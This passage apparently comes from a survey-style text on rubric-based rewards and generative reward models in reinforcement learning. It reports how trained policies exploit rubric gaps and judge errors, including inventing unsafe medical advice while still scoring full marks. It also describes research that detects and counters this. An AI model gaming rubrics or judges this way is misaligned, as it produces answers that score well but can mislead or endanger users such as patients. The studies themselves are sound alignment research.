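Rubrics helped, but about two-thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9% came from showing the judge a reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer were hardly better than the reference answer alone. A single list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

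None of these comparisons includes a reward model trained on preference pairs, so they show an advantage only over plain grades from a judge. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour policies trained with rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, a more independent test, the relative gain over plain grades was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining answer checks on closed questions with rubrics on open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics when the final answer happens to be right.

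### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric gives no credit or penalty for anything its writer left out. An answer to the paracetamol question that meets all four criteria still scores 1 if it also invents a dangerous home remedy. Training makes such gaps more important, because it rewards the policy only for meeting the listed criteria, and the policy can lose other qualities without penalty.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this in medicine. Three strong LLM judges compared a trained policy's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Errors in checking the criteria can't easily explain this reversal, because the training run already used a strong checker and the same class of judges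 made both comparisons. The judgments made without the rubric may have their own biases, though, and they don't show which answers would have helped patients more.

The judge that marks the criteria can also be wrong. If it accepts "take care with other medicines" as a warning about cold remedies, the policy can earn full marks for unhelpful advice. To track such errors, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family re-mark the answers every 20 training steps, then counts the criteria that only the training judge accepted. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. The stronger judge can make mistakes too.

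In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge a known bias and watch for when a policy starts to exploit it. Because they know the bias, they can separate its effect from those of the many other biases that act together in ordinary training.

One proposed remedy hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. This makes it harder to tailor answers to particular wordings, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Unless the developer protects the essential criteria, a step could also hide the one on the correct dose, and answer B would then meet all the others. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts, and presents this as an addition to measures taken during training.

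Even with better criteria, someone has to choose the weights, and deciding that a warning is worth 0.9 and a next step 0.3 is itself a preference. The weights Gunjal and colleagues chose had no measurable benefit. Policies scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In this experiment, including a wide range of criteria mattered more than ranking them. Still, a doctor can read a written weight and object to it, which is hard to do with the weights inside a reward model.

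### Scorers that state their reasons

Having a scorer explain each choice is another way to make its priorities visible. A *generative reward model* writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually train it with a reward of 1 for matching the rater's choice and 0 otherwise, but with only two options, it can often match the rater for a bad reason.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often models chose the same answer as a human rater but gave a flawed critique. They used pairs from HelpSteer3 whose raters had explained their choices. This happened 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. In one example, the rater rejected an answer about the causes of the French Revolution for historical inaccuracies. The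 model rejected the same answer, but called both answers factually correct and praised the structure of the one it preferred.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave the model extra reward for finding the rater's reasons. A wrong choice scores 0, a right choice scores 1, and a right choice with a matching critique scores 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from the model's critique and the rater's, then computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that match the rater's with the share of the rater's points that the model found. The critiques match if F1 exceeds 0.5. If the rater made two points and the model makes three, one of which matches, F1 is only 0.4 and the model gets no bonus. Scoring critiques only by how many of the rater's points they included tended to cause reward hacking, since the model could list every complaint it could think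 of.

This comparison gave the right verdict on 86% of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand. When GPT-5 mini judged the critiques without the rater's reasons, it was right only 49% of the time. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did consistently better when trained with the bonus than when trained on choices alone, and their lead was stable after about 70 steps. NVIDIA's earlier model had learned to imitate raters' explanations and became less accurate overall. The newer method uses the explanations to check the model's own reasoning, which may be why they helped.

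Most preference datasets don't include written reasons. To use those datasets too, the team trained a second reward model to predict the reward for a critique, and kept updating it as the first model's critiques changed. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all of the data.

### RightDiff: deciding which differences count

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a generative reward model to build a small rubric for each pair of answers. The model lists the differences between the two answers and labels each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner. A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, sound reasoning or an explicit requirement in the prompt. Length, decorative formatting and filler are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

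The researchers had a large language model carry out these steps separately to produce training examples. When writing the criteria, the model received the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to choose an answer first and invent criteria to justify the choice. The researchers discarded examples whose winner didn't match the original label, then used the material differences and criteria from the rest as reference evidence.

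In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the model picks the right winner and 0 if not. The second is the share of points in the reference evidence that the model's stated differences and criteria match. A model that picks the right winner and matches three of four reference points therefore scores 0.75, while one that picks the wrong winner scores 0 whatever its reasons. Each statement can match only one reference point, so a vague remark can't earn credit several times. A limit on the number of statements stops the model from listing everything.

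The table shows what these rules contributed for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the rate of correct choices without matching evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the right winner only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Winner and evidence rewards added together | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
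| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding a scorer only for picking the right winner improved its accuracy on RewardBench but reduced it on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong answer. It also nearly doubled the rate of unsupported choices. This is good evidence that a scorer can rely more on shortcuts even as its accuracy on an easier benchmark improves. However, a choice counts as unsupported when the scorer's reason differs from a language model's evidence, which may be incomplete.

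Chen, Huang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks. In their table, RightDiff has the highest overall score on RM-Bench and the highest average across the two benchmarks, but several models score higher on RewardBench, including the 2024 model ArmoRM, at 90.4%. The table also omits Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose 82.6% on RM-Bench, mentioned earlier, is higher than RightDiff's 76.1%.

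The team then used the scorer to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 56.4%, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 42.5%. Both were the best results in the comparison, but a policy trained with an ordinary Skywork reward model came close, at 55.1% and 41.5%. The results don't clearly support the claim that RightDiff is less affected by answer length than other scorers, because adjusting for length lowered its policy's AlpacaEval win rate by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the Skywork policy.

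RightDiff's definition of a material difference is also a judgment about what makes an answer good. It covers factual errors and broken instructions but not practical usefulness, so it doesn't settle how to treat a helpful but unrequested next step. Because the criteria come from differences between the two answers, a warning that both omit never becomes a criterion. On the paracetamol question, for example, RightDiff could miss that neither answer mentions the patient's liver disease.
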